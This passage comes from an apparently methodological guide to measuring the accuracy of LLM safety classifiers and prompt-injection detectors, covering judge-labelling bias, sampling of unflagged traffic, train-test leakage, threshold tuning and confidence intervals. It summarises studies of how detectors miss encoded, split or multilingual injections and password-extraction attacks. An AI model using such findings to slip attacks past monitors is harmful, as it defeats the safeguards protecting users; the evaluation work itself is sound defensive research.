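For safety classifiers, the most likely version is that people review the flagged outputs and an LLM judge labels the rest. In the example with 10,000 outputs, suppose the judge labels all 9,000 unflagged outputs and identifies only half of the 90 harmful ones. If it makes no other mistakes, the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 92% instead of 85%. If the judge instead identifies 90% of the harmful outputs but also mislabels 1% of the harmless ones, it labels about 170 unflagged outputs as harmful, and sensitivity appears to be 75%.

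Rechecking only the labels that count against a classifier has a similar effect, because labels that are wrong in its favour are not corrected. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) rechecked only the 84 of 600 responses on which its automated evaluator and a human labeller disagreed, and the evaluator's measured miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%.

De Groot and colleagues advise researchers who must use two reference standards to report the results for each separately. For a classifier, that would mean reporting the precision of its flags, based on human review, separately from the judge's estimate of its misses.

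### Near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) is one of the largest human checks of LLM judges, with 6,642 labelled outputs. It concludes that judges perform, on average, only slightly better than a coin flip when researchers use them to measure how well models resist attacks. How the team chose outputs to label limits how far that conclusion applies.

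The team attacked four open-weight models with harmful requests from a public benchmark. They ran a judge called StrongREJECT on all the outputs, and people labelled only those it scored as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and paid outside workers to label 4,272 more, on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A label of 3 or more counted as harmful. When the team rechecked 90 of the outside assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

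People judged 1,437 of the labelled outputs harmful (about 22%) and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the percentages, giving 78% for the harmful outputs and 22% for the harmless ones. The counts are probably right, since the paper also reports that the number of outputs falls as the harm score rises.

The team then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 outputs: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. Half of the outputs were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on one group of outputs and 58% on another. On outputs from one model, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so a different threshold would not have helped much.

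#### What the labels can establish

The study found that about one in five StrongREJECT flags was correct in this mix of models and attacks. It also found that the other four judges were bad at separating StrongREJECT's correct flags from its mistaken ones, which is useful to know for anyone who planned to use one of them to confirm StrongREJECT's verdicts.

The study cannot estimate how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it passed. The paper corrects its reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms but doesn't add back any successful attacks the judge missed.

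The study also doesn't measure the other four judges' accuracy on unfiltered outputs. One judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless output in the set, and the filtering had removed most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 6,000 of 100,000 outputs, of which 1,300 are harmful and 4,700 are harmless, and all the unflagged outputs are harmless. Suppose also that a second judge correctly classifies 55% of each flagged group and 99% of the unflagged outputs. Its accuracy would be 55% on the flagged outputs but about 96% on all 100,000.

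| Second judge | On the flagged outputs | On all outputs |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy | 55% | 96% |
| Share of its flags that are right | 25% | 19% |

This judge appears to perform at chance on the filtered set, but its overall false positive rate is 3.1%. About four in five of its flags would still be wrong because harmful outputs are so rare in the invented data. The paper's warning that false alarms can inflate attack success rates could therefore hold even if the judges were much better than chance on unfiltered outputs.

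The filter may also have inflated the judges' measured sensitivity. StrongREJECT had flagged every harmful output in the set, and these outputs may be easier for other judges to detect too. The judges could be less sensitive to the harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed.

The team explain that labelling unflagged outputs would have spent their budget on obvious refusals. They also acknowledge in an appendix that the filter probably increased the share of non-refusals. A limited budget is a good reason not to label every unflagged output, but labelling a random sample of several hundred would have given at least a rough idea of what StrongREJECT missed.

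In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, annotators by contrast labelled 500 outputs that included both those an LLM judge had called safe and those it had called unsafe. They did not see the judge's verdicts. They found 186 unsafe outputs, of which the judge had missed three, and 314 safe ones, of which it had flagged 43. The paper gives the false negative rate as 3/500, but the rate is usually calculated over unsafe outputs only, which gives 3/186, or 1.6%. Readers can make this correction because the paper reports all four counts. The sample was stratified, so the rates would also need weighting if outputs in different strata had different chances of selection.

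### Flag rates in production

A company that monitors a deployed classifier always knows what fraction of outputs it flags. This flag rate counts both harmful outputs and false alarms, so it is not a false positive rate, and it does not show how many harmful outputs the classifier missed. The table shows three invented companies, each flagging 1,000 out of a million outputs.

| | Company A | Company B | Company C |
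|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 900 | 500 | 500 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful outputs missed | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 91% | 9% |

Reviewing the flagged outputs would distinguish company A from the other two, but not B from C, because their flagged outputs look exactly alike. A low flag rate, such as the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for Anthropic's system, limits how high the false positive rate can be, but it is compatible with any sensitivity.

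Changes in the flag rate are just as ambiguous. If flags fall by half after an update, the new version may raise fewer false alarms or miss more attacks, or attackers may have gone elsewhere. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, make the same point about social media companies that publish the number of posts they remove. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation without defining accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall. They argue that platforms can calculate recall by dividing the number of violating posts removed by the estimated total on the platform, including those the moderation system left up.

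User reports do not make up for the missing labels on unflagged content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing company Pinterest measures how much policy-violating content its users see. They note that people do not always report harmful content they were looking for, and that confirmed reports correlated only weakly with measured prevalence. Reports are likely to be even less informative for jailbreaks, since a person who gets forbidden help from a chatbot has no reason to report it.

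### Sampling unflagged traffic

The company can learn about misses by reviewing a random sample of the outputs the classifier passed. A simple random sample is inefficient when harmful outputs are rare. If 190 of 999,000 unflagged outputs are harmful, a random sample of 4,000 will contain fewer than one harmful output on average.

Dividing the unflagged outputs by classifier score and sampling more heavily just below the threshold is usually better. Suppose a company screens a million outputs a week. It reviews all 1,000 flagged outputs and finds 500 harmful ones, then reviews 4,000 unflagged outputs, sampled as follows.

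| Score band | Outputs | Reviewed | Outputs that each represents | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| Middle | 45,000 | 1,000 | 45 | 2 | 90 |
| Lowest | 950,000 | 2,000 | 475 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated sensitivity is 500/690, or 72%. The reviewers also found 27 missed outputs, which the company can use to improve the classifier.

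The lowest band could still contain many misses. If reviewers find no misses in *n* randomly chosen outputs, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Here that is 0.15% of 950,000 outputs, or 1,425 possible misses, which would reduce sensitivity to 24%. To limit the possible misses to 100, reviewers would have to read about 28,500 outputs from this band and find none.

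#### What it costs

If a review takes two minutes, the 4,000 reviews take 133 hours, or a week's work for a little over three full-time reviewers. At $30 an hour, they cost $4,000. Reading 28,500 outputs would take 950 hours and cost $28,500. The company could instead read 2,000 from the lowest band every week and pool the results, reaching the same total in about 14 weeks. This works only if the classifier and its traffic stay much the same during that time. The sampling also intrudes on users' privacy, because nearly all of the outputs belong to people who have done nothing wrong.

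Dobi and colleagues report that LLM judges cut Pinterest's labelling costs by more than 90% compared with human review, with decisions of similar quality. The company still compares the judge's labels with human ones on a random subsample to detect changes in the judge's error rates.

Dobi and colleagues warn that reviewers' false alarms do the most damage when violations are rare. In the company's sample, one such mistake in the lowest band would add 475 to the estimated number of misses and reduce the estimated sensitivity from 72% to 43%. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss, which takes little work when there are only 27.

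#### Choosing the score

Sampling near the threshold helps only if the misses are there. Biswas found that injection detectors tend to be confident when they miss attacks, so many of the misses will probably be in the lowest score band. The company can instead sort the unflagged outputs with a different model, preferably one from another developer that is less likely to make the same mistakes.

If every output has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the evaluator weights the results accordingly, a poor choice of score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. At Pinterest, an item's chance of selection rises with its risk score and number of views, and a small constant in the formula keeps even the lowest-scoring items eligible. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that, on two academic question sets, samples stratified by language models' stated confidence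 gave estimates of accuracy with little bias, even though that confidence was miscalibrated.

A company may care more about catching harmful outputs than about measuring its classifier. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a weak judge's scores to decide which responses people should read, aiming to keep the share of unsafe responses that escape review below a chosen limit. The tests used two collections in which 21% and 30% of responses were unsafe. Ordinary traffic has a far smaller share, so the tests are weak evidence of how many reviews such a limit would require in production.

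A company that can review only flagged outputs can still publish the share of flags that were correct, as long as it doesn't present that figure as the classifier's overall accuracy. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) handles a similar limitation well. It looked for wrong answer keys in cybersecurity benchmarks by checking questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key marked that answer wrong. It confirmed errors in 23.8% of the cases it examined, but did not extend that rate to the full benchmarks because it had not selected the questions at random.

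## Keeping development data and threshold choice out of the test

Even perfectly labelled prompts make a poor test if the developer used them, or close variants of them, to build the classifier, because the classifier can then score well by recognising familiar material.

Machine-learning researchers try to prevent this by dividing their data into three parts. They train the classifier on a training set, choose its settings and threshold on a tuning set, and measure its accuracy on a test set. (Many papers call the tuning set a "validation set", which can confuse clinical readers, because validation in medicine usually means testing on new patients.) The parts can still overlap in several ways, some hard to notice.

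| Form of overlap | Example | Clinical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items | Two public collections contain the same jailbreak | One patient enrols twice |
| Near-duplicates and shared templates | A benchmark maker inserts one attack into fifty emails | Researchers take several X-rays of one patient |
| Same source dataset | Test prompts come from the collections used in training | Test patients come from the hospital that supplied the training data |
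| Benchmarks in undisclosed training data | The underlying language model learned from web pages that include the benchmark | No close counterpart for a blood test |
| Repeated tuning against one test set | A developer tries twenty versions and publishes the best score | Researchers choose a cut-off on the patients used to measure accuracy |

### Splitting by patient and testing at another hospital

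A dentist may take 14 to 20 X-rays to cover one patient's whole mouth. If researchers split a collection of these images at random, images of the same mouth will usually land in both the training set and the test set. Researchers can prevent this by putting all of a patient's images in the same set. Hashim, Gismalla and colleagues (2026) made this one of the questions in their review of software that measures bone loss around teeth, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*. Sleep researchers face the same problem when they cut a night's recording into segments. *Artificial intelligence for sleep-disordered breathing* (2026), a review of 218 studies, recorded whether researchers had split their data by participant or by segment.

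Even when data are split by patient, the training and test patients may share a hospital, a scanner and doctors. External validation uses patients from somewhere else, and temporal validation uses patients from a later period. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) pooled studies of software that detects broken bones on CT scans. Sensitivity was 94% (95% confidence interval 88% to 97%) in 14 studies with internal test sets and 85% (77% to 91%) in 16 studies with external ones. Specificity was about the same, at 91% and 92%. The studies tested different software, so the test sets may not explain the whole gap in sensitivity.

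External validation is rare even in medicine. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) surveyed 13 years of high-impact medical informatics journals and found that fewer than 4% of studies had tested a system on data from a different setting. Only two of the dental studies used an external test set. *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Experts in Temporomandibular Joint MRI Interpretation* (2026) covers five studies of software that reads scans of the jaw joint. Two trained the software on earlier patients and tested it on later ones, and one included a test at another institution. The studies generally did not make clear whether all of a patient's images were kept in either the training set or the test set, rather than split between them.

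Researchers following the STARD-AI checklist report whether they took their data from an open repository. They also report the size of each dataset used in development and testing, the characteristics of the training, validation and test sets, and how any external dataset differs from the others. No item mentions duplicates or requires a split by patient. Researchers could therefore complete every item and still have near-copies of the test cases in the training data.

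For a safety classifier, the nearest equivalent of a patient is the shared source of several related prompts, such as an attack template, a host document or a conversation. The nearest equivalent of a hospital is a source dataset or a customer.

### Finding copies and shared templates

A program can find identical prompts easily, but finding near-duplicates requires a definition of similarity. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe a common method in *GATE AI*, a vendor's report on its own injection and jailbreak detector. They break each text into overlapping five-character strings, then divide the number of distinct strings two texts share by the number of distinct strings across both. They group texts for which this ratio, called the Jaccard similarity, is about 0.8 or higher. A technique called MinHash estimates the similarity without comparing every pair in full.

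The cut-off works better for long prompts than for short ones. Replacing one five-letter word changes nine of a prompt's overlapping five-character strings. A 500-character prompt has 496 of these strings, so the two versions have a similarity of about 0.96 and end up in the same group. A 50-character prompt has only 46, so the similarity is about 0.67 and the method treats two almost identical attacks as unrelated.

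Long host documents have the opposite effect. If a benchmark maker adds two unrelated 100-character injections to the same 2,000-character email, the two resulting texts have a similarity of about 0.91. Grouping them is sensible, because a classifier could otherwise learn to recognise the email. An evaluator who knows how a dataset was generated can group its items by template and host document instead of by text similarity.

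Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that heavy paraphrasing, translation and encoding can defeat their method. They suggest adding sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find reworded copies.

### Leaving out whole datasets

The habits of a dataset's makers, such as a fixed layout or a favourite opening phrase, remain after duplicates are removed. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much classifiers gain from training on other prompts from the same source. Fomin, who works at Zenity, combined 18 public datasets containing 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The attacks included jailbreaks, prompt injections, direct requests for harmful content and attempts to extract a password. Fomin then trained linear probes on the activations of four language models.

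In five-fold cross-validation, a researcher divides the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set. Almost every dataset therefore contributes to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

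| Model supplying the activations | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with whole datasets left out | Reported gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points, so one of the three figures in that row is slightly wrong.) Fomin chose which layer of the Gemma and Qwen models to probe by comparing accuracy on the left-out datasets. This slightly inflates the third column for those models, so their true gaps may be larger.

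AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912, but error rates on some datasets changed far more. The Enron dataset consists of business emails, all labelled benign. The Llama probe flagged 0.8% of the test emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when Fomin left Enron out of training. For Mosscap, which contains only attempts to extract a password, the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. Accuracy on the SafeGuard dataset fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, which could matter for a gap as small as SafeGuard's but hardly for the other two.

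The results also varied between models. With InjecAgent left out of training, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of its attacks, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. Both probes had an AUC above 0.99 in cross-validation, so a developer could not have predicted this difference from the usual test.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only benign prompts. In a single-class dataset, anything that identifies the source also reveals the label. For example, every Mosscap prompt came with the same instructions about protecting the password "LIGHTHOUSE". A probe could label the whole dataset correctly by detecting those instructions, without learning how people try to extract passwords.

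To test how recognisable the datasets were, Fomin trained another classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, which separates activations into components that are easier to interpret. A version that used the raw activations, as the main probes did, was right 89.1% of the time.

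The published dataset sizes are enough to calculate how well this shortcut could perform. A program could identify the source dataset of every prompt and score the prompt by the share of attacks in that dataset. It could not distinguish an attack from a benign prompt in the same dataset, but it would still have an AUC of about 0.97 on Fomin's collection. If it instead guessed the more common label in each dataset, it would be right about 90% of the time.

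That calculation does not prove that the probes took the shortcut. Fomin found that 14 of a probe's 50 most heavily weighted features lost at least half their weight when some dataset was missing from training. But disabling all 14 barely changed the probe's performance, apparently because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, which changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The largest drop came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the source dataset. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps to identify attacks, so removing it can lower accuracy.

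#### Datasets with both attacks and benign prompts

Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, because it also appears on datasets that contain both classes. On five mixed datasets, Fomin found that accuracy averaged 12.5 points lower when a dataset was absent from training, with gaps ranging from 3.4 to 22.2 points. Fomin left out BIPIA because 95% of its prompts are attacks. Including it raised the average gap to 41.1 points.

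These figures are differences in accuracy at a fixed threshold, so they are not directly comparable with the 8.4-point difference in AUC. Fomin also seems to have applied the restriction only to the datasets being averaged, not to the training data, so the probes could still have learned shortcuts from the single-class datasets. The result shows that the gap exists within mixed datasets, but not how large it would be for a classifier trained only on mixed data.

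A developer can weaken the shortcut by taking both attacks and similar benign prompts from each source. For AI agents, a good way to do this is to run the same task with and without an injection, as Kale and Vishwanath did with their clean twins.

### Withholding attack types

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* compared two ways of splitting a synthetic dataset of 5,441 prompts. Most of the prompts combined one of 12 task descriptions with one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction. With a random split, the classifier's accuracy was 100%. Accuracy fell to 75.5% with the second split, which tested the classifier on documents, wording and three types of attack that were not in the training set: encoded text, instructions divided into pieces, and attacks in other languages.

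In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Most prompts began with one of the 12 task descriptions, so many of these matches probably reflect a shared opening rather than a fully copied prompt. The figure is still a useful warning because calculating it takes only a few lines of code.

The results by category suggest that new attack types and new wording caused different errors. The classifier caught every attack of the types seen in training, even in new documents, but only 18% of the encoded attacks. It also wrongly flagged 21.5% of harmless instructions addressed to human readers, such as a request to correct a due date. It had made neither kind of error on the random split.

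With only 24 examples of encoded and divided attacks, the classifier's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test set of the remaining attacks of those types and all the benign prompts. The classifier also improved on attacks built from different templates, so it had not merely memorised the 24 examples.

However, the study also tested harmless prompts in unfamiliar encodings. The classifier correctly passed 92% of these prompts before it was given the 24 examples and 9% afterwards, because it had learned to treat encoding itself as a sign of an attack. The main test set contained no harmless encoded prompts, so testing on it could not have revealed this. An evaluator who withholds an attack type should also collect harmless prompts in the same form.

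The study's results for deepset's public detector show how a familiar data source can raise a detector's scores. The detector had trained on one part of deepset's own dataset. On the other part, it caught 98.3% of 60 injections and passed all 56 legitimate prompts, while the other three detectors caught between 22% and 42% of the injections. But it flagged 79% of the benign prompts in the study's own test set, a problem that a company testing only on deepset's data would have missed.

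### Whether leaving out a dataset is too severe

A developer could reasonably object that nobody would deploy a classifier trained this way. When Fomin left Enron out of the training data, the probe lost its main source of benign emails but kept thousands of malicious ones from the LLMail-Inject contest. It may therefore have learned to treat emails as suspicious. Anyone building an email filter would have trained it on benign emails too, so the 17.4% false positive rate may be a poor estimate of that filter's rate.

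The definition of "malicious" also varies between datasets. Some of Fomin's datasets contain plain requests for harmful content, and others contain injections that would be harmful only in an AI agent's inbox. A probe that learned one definition will do badly on another, as a pneumonia test would if researchers scored it on asthma. Leaving out a dataset can also change the mix of easy and difficult cases. The resulting fall in accuracy therefore combines several effects.

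But most companies' own traffic is a new source for the classifier. A company that buys a classifier trained on public datasets is in much the same position as someone testing Fomin's probe on Enron, because the vendor has never seen the company's emails. Random cross-validation estimates how the classifier would perform on more prompts from the vendor's collections, which few buyers need to know.

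Leaving out one dataset at a time can still be too lenient a test. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct requests for harmful content, so a probe trained without one can still learn from the other. The probe's average accuracy on the two was 71.1% when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but 44.6% when Fomin left out the whole category. Leaving out one dataset also does not remove copies of its prompts from the others. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact copies in other datasets, all of them benign prompts in datasets with no attacks.

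Fomin acknowledges that the method can be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on the datasets. It is better suited to testing whether a classifier transfers to a new source than to forecasting how it will perform for a particular company. An evaluator should report the result beside that of an ordinary test that keeps related prompts together. If the two results differ widely, a buyer needs to try the classifier on their own traffic before relying on either.

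A vendor with many customers, and permission to use their data, could train on prompts from 25 companies and test on prompts from five others. This is better than leaving out a public benchmark because it more closely resembles testing at another hospital. It also shows a new customer how well the classifier works for companies whose prompts weren't in the training data.

### Benchmarks in undisclosed training data

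None of these splits controls what the underlying language model learned before the developer started work. Goehausen and Sousa write that several public injection datasets, including deepset's and BIPIA, "almost certainly appear" in the training data of modern models. If so, leaving BIPIA out of a classifier's own training does not make BIPIA new to the underlying model.

People outside the model's developer usually can't check whether the training data included the test prompts, and the size of the effect on classifiers is unclear. A model may gain little from having read an attack without a label, but it may gain more if the web page also explained that the text was an attack. The safest remedy is to write new attacks and benign prompts after the model's training cutoff and keep them private until the test is over.

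An evaluator can also compare results on old and new prompts of the same type. A lower score on the new ones could result from earlier exposure to the old ones or from a real change in the attacks. Biswas cites other research in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over several months as attacks changed. Writing new examples with an old template would help separate the two explanations.

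### Thresholds chosen on the test data

A threshold is part of the classifier, so choosing it on the test data is a form of training on the test data. Suppose a developer wants a false positive rate of at most 1% and has 200 benign test prompts. The developer lowers the threshold to just above the third-highest benign score, so the classifier flags exactly two of the 200 and the measured false positive rate is 1% by construction.

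On new benign prompts from the same source, the expected false positive rate is 3/201, or about 1.5%. The actual rate could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 3.6%, depending on which 200 prompts the developer collected. With 2,000 benign prompts, the expected rate is 1.05% and the range narrows to about 0.65% to 1.5%. The measured sensitivity can also be too high, because an unusually easy set of benign prompts allows a lower threshold, which catches more attacks.

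*Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection of optimal cutoff* (Leeflang and colleagues, 2008) examined the mechanisms and size of this bias, and possible solutions to it. Most research on the subject used simulated test scores. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) instead used real questionnaire answers from 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression.

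Levis and colleagues treated these people as a complete population, in which a score of 8 or higher was the best cut-off. They drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and chose the best cut-off separately for each sample, as many published studies do. This overstated sensitivity by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Specificity stayed within one point of its true value. A sample of 100 contained only about ten people with depression, so a cut-off that happened to suit those ten could look much better than it was.

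Small samples also produce unstable cut-offs. Levis and colleagues describe an earlier study of a postnatal depression questionnaire in which the apparent best cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 across samples of 100. They also cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median sample size of 194. Of the studies that found a best cut-off different from the standard one, 40% recommended using their own.

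STARD-AI asks authors to distinguish pre-specified cut-offs from exploratory ones, and classifier evaluations should do the same. If a paper gives sensitivity "at a 1% false positive rate", readers need to know whether the evaluator chose the threshold using the test prompts or fixed it beforehand.

#### Choosing the best of many versions

Repeated testing has a similar effect even if nobody adjusts the threshold. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a classifier, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and tests them on 400 attacks. Chance alone gives each result a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the twenty would have a measured sensitivity of about 93% on average. Versions of one classifier tend to miss the same attacks, so the inflation would usually be smaller in practice.

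Public benchmarks are particularly vulnerable to bias because developers can test against them as often as they like and publish only the final score. Reporting how many versions the developer tried would help readers judge the result, but only a new test set can remove the bias.

### How far a fixed threshold moves

Fixing the threshold in advance prevents tuning it on the test data, but the false positive rate can still change when the texts come from a different source. The table shows how often Biswas's three detectors flagged other benign texts at the threshold where each had flagged 1% of deepset's 399 benign prompts.

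| Detector | deepset prompts, used to set the threshold | Benign prompts from a jailbreak collection | BIPIA documents | NotInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| PromptGuard-2-86M | 1.0% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 19.2% |
| PromptGuard-2-22M | 1.0% | 19.6% | 2.7% | 13.0% |

NotInject was designed to provoke false alarms, so its high false-alarm rates are less surprising than the others. No detector stayed near 1% on all the sets. ProtectAI v2 stayed close to that rate on the jailbreak collection's benign prompts but flagged two in five ordinary documents. Each threshold depended on only about four prompts (1% of 399), which may account for some of the variation in rates between sets.

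The false positive rate can also fall, which may mean that the classifier is missing attacks. Biswas used the language model Qwen2.5-7B as a fourth detector, again with a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on the deepset prompts. On documents with injections that changed the form of the model's answer, the detector separated attacks from benign documents fairly well (an AUC of 0.909), but nearly all the scores were below the threshold, so it flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents and about a fifth of the attacks. An evaluator who chose a new threshold on those documents could have reported a much higher sensitivity than a company would get by deploying the original threshold.

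In Fomin's tests, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on the BIPIA and deepset datasets to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset would have made the probe look better than any single threshold could. In deployment, there is usually no way to tell which benchmark a prompt resembles.

### Gate AI's single threshold

Goehausen and Sousa tested their detector, Gate, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks, and their main results use the same threshold for every benchmark. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that kept the overall false positive rate at or below 1%. At that threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks and flagged 1.0% of benign prompts. They also report results at a threshold of 0.5, where Gate caught 98.9% of attacks and flagged 4.2% of benign prompts. Reporting both rates for each threshold prevents a reader from pairing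 the 98.9% detection rate with the 1.0% false positive rate.

The report also shows how much separate thresholds can help. On a sample of 125 BIPIA prompts, Gate's F1 rose from 80.2% at the shared threshold to 91.9% after Goehausen and Sousa chose a threshold for that sample. They did this to match competitors' published false positive rates, and they acknowledge that it is "double-dipping". But for competitors other than Lakera Guard, their main table gives the matched result only where the new threshold improves Gate's score, which favours their own product.

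Goehausen and Sousa's main results also deserve caution because they come from a random split by individual prompt. They use the split that keeps near-duplicates together only as a check. They say in one passage that they chose the threshold on the predictions used for the final results, and in another that they chose it on separate data. If the first account is right, the 1.0% false positive rate is partly a product of that choice.

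One of their checks for leakage cannot detect it. They shuffled the correct labels and compared them with the detector's existing predictions, which matched no better than chance. Any detector would produce that result, with or without leakage, because shuffled labels are unrelated to its predictions. Using a single threshold is good practice for other evaluators to copy, but the results need an independent test.

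### A procedure for separating development from testing

An evaluator can prevent most of these problems by following five steps in order.

1. **Group related prompts.** Remove exact copies, then group near-duplicates, prompts from one template, attacks in one host document and messages in one conversation. Check by hand any copies that have conflicting labels.
2. **Split by source and date.** Keep each group on one side of the split. Reserve at least one whole source and the most recent prompts for testing. Where possible, choose test sources that contain both attacks and similar benign prompts.
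3. **Fix the threshold on separate data.** Use prompts that are in neither the training set nor the test set, and record the threshold, the classifier's version and its settings before testing.
4. **Test once.** If the developer changes the classifier after seeing the results, treat that test set as tuning data and collect another for the final figures.
5. **Report how far the false positive rate moved.** Give the rate on the data used to set the threshold beside the rate on each test set, along with the sensitivity at the same threshold.

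Evaluators have to group copies of the same attack before splitting the data by date, because people copy old jailbreaks into new collections. An attack from January may reappear in a dataset published in June, and without grouping, a cutoff between those dates would put one copy in the development data and the other in the test data.

A developer with little data may be reluctant to reserve a whole source for testing. Cross-validation can help if each source takes a turn as the test set and the developer chooses the threshold again each time without using that source. The developer can then train the final classifier on all the data, but should state that the published figures describe the method of building the classifier, not the exact version for sale.

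The final table might look like this for an invented classifier.

| Data | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold data | 1.0% | 94% |
| Test prompts from the same sources, three months later | 1.4% | 90% |
| Test prompts from a source absent from development | 6.2% | 71% |

A company whose traffic resembles the original sources could expect roughly the results in the second row. A company with documents unlike those sources should prepare for results closer to the third row, and should test the classifier on a sample of its own benign traffic before letting it block anything.

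## How many prompts are enough, and which results count

A company that tests a classifier on its own traffic has to decide how many prompts to collect. Suppose the classifier catches 57 of 60 attacks. The measured sensitivity is 95%, but another 60 attacks from the same source would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated studies. For 57 out of 60, one such method, the Wilson interval, gives 86% to 98%, so the classifier may miss as many as one attack in seven or as few as one in 60.

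STARD 2015 asks authors to report a confidence interval with every estimate. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, explain that a study can only estimate a test's sensitivity, and that small studies do so imprecisely. They also ask for the actual counts, because authors quite often miscalculate the percentages.

### Intervals near 0% and 100%

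The usual textbook interval for a measured rate *p* in *n* prompts is:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This formula, the normal approximation, assumes that estimates from repeated studies would follow a bell curve. For 57 attacks caught out of 60, it gives an interval of 89.5% to 100.5%, but the true rate can't exceed 100%. If the classifier catches all 60, the part after the ± is zero and the interval is just 100%, which wrongly implies that no uncertainty remains after 60 prompts.

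The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

One way to calculate a confidence interval is to check each possible true rate and keep those under which the observed result would not be surprising. This method calculates the expected scatter from the possible true rate instead of the measured one, so the scatter isn't zero even when the classifier makes no mistakes. For 60 correct results out of 60, the interval is 94% to 100%.

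Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations and found that the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which are just as easy to calculate. They decline to name a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe.

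Even thousands of prompts can be too few to use the normal approximation for a false positive rate, because its accuracy depends more on the number of errors than on the number of prompts. If a classifier's true false positive rate is 0.1%, an evaluator who tests it on 3,000 benign prompts should expect about three false alarms. The approximation's 95% interval would then contain the true rate only about 80% of the time, mainly because its upper end is too low whenever the classifier raises one false alarm or none.

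### When there are no false alarms

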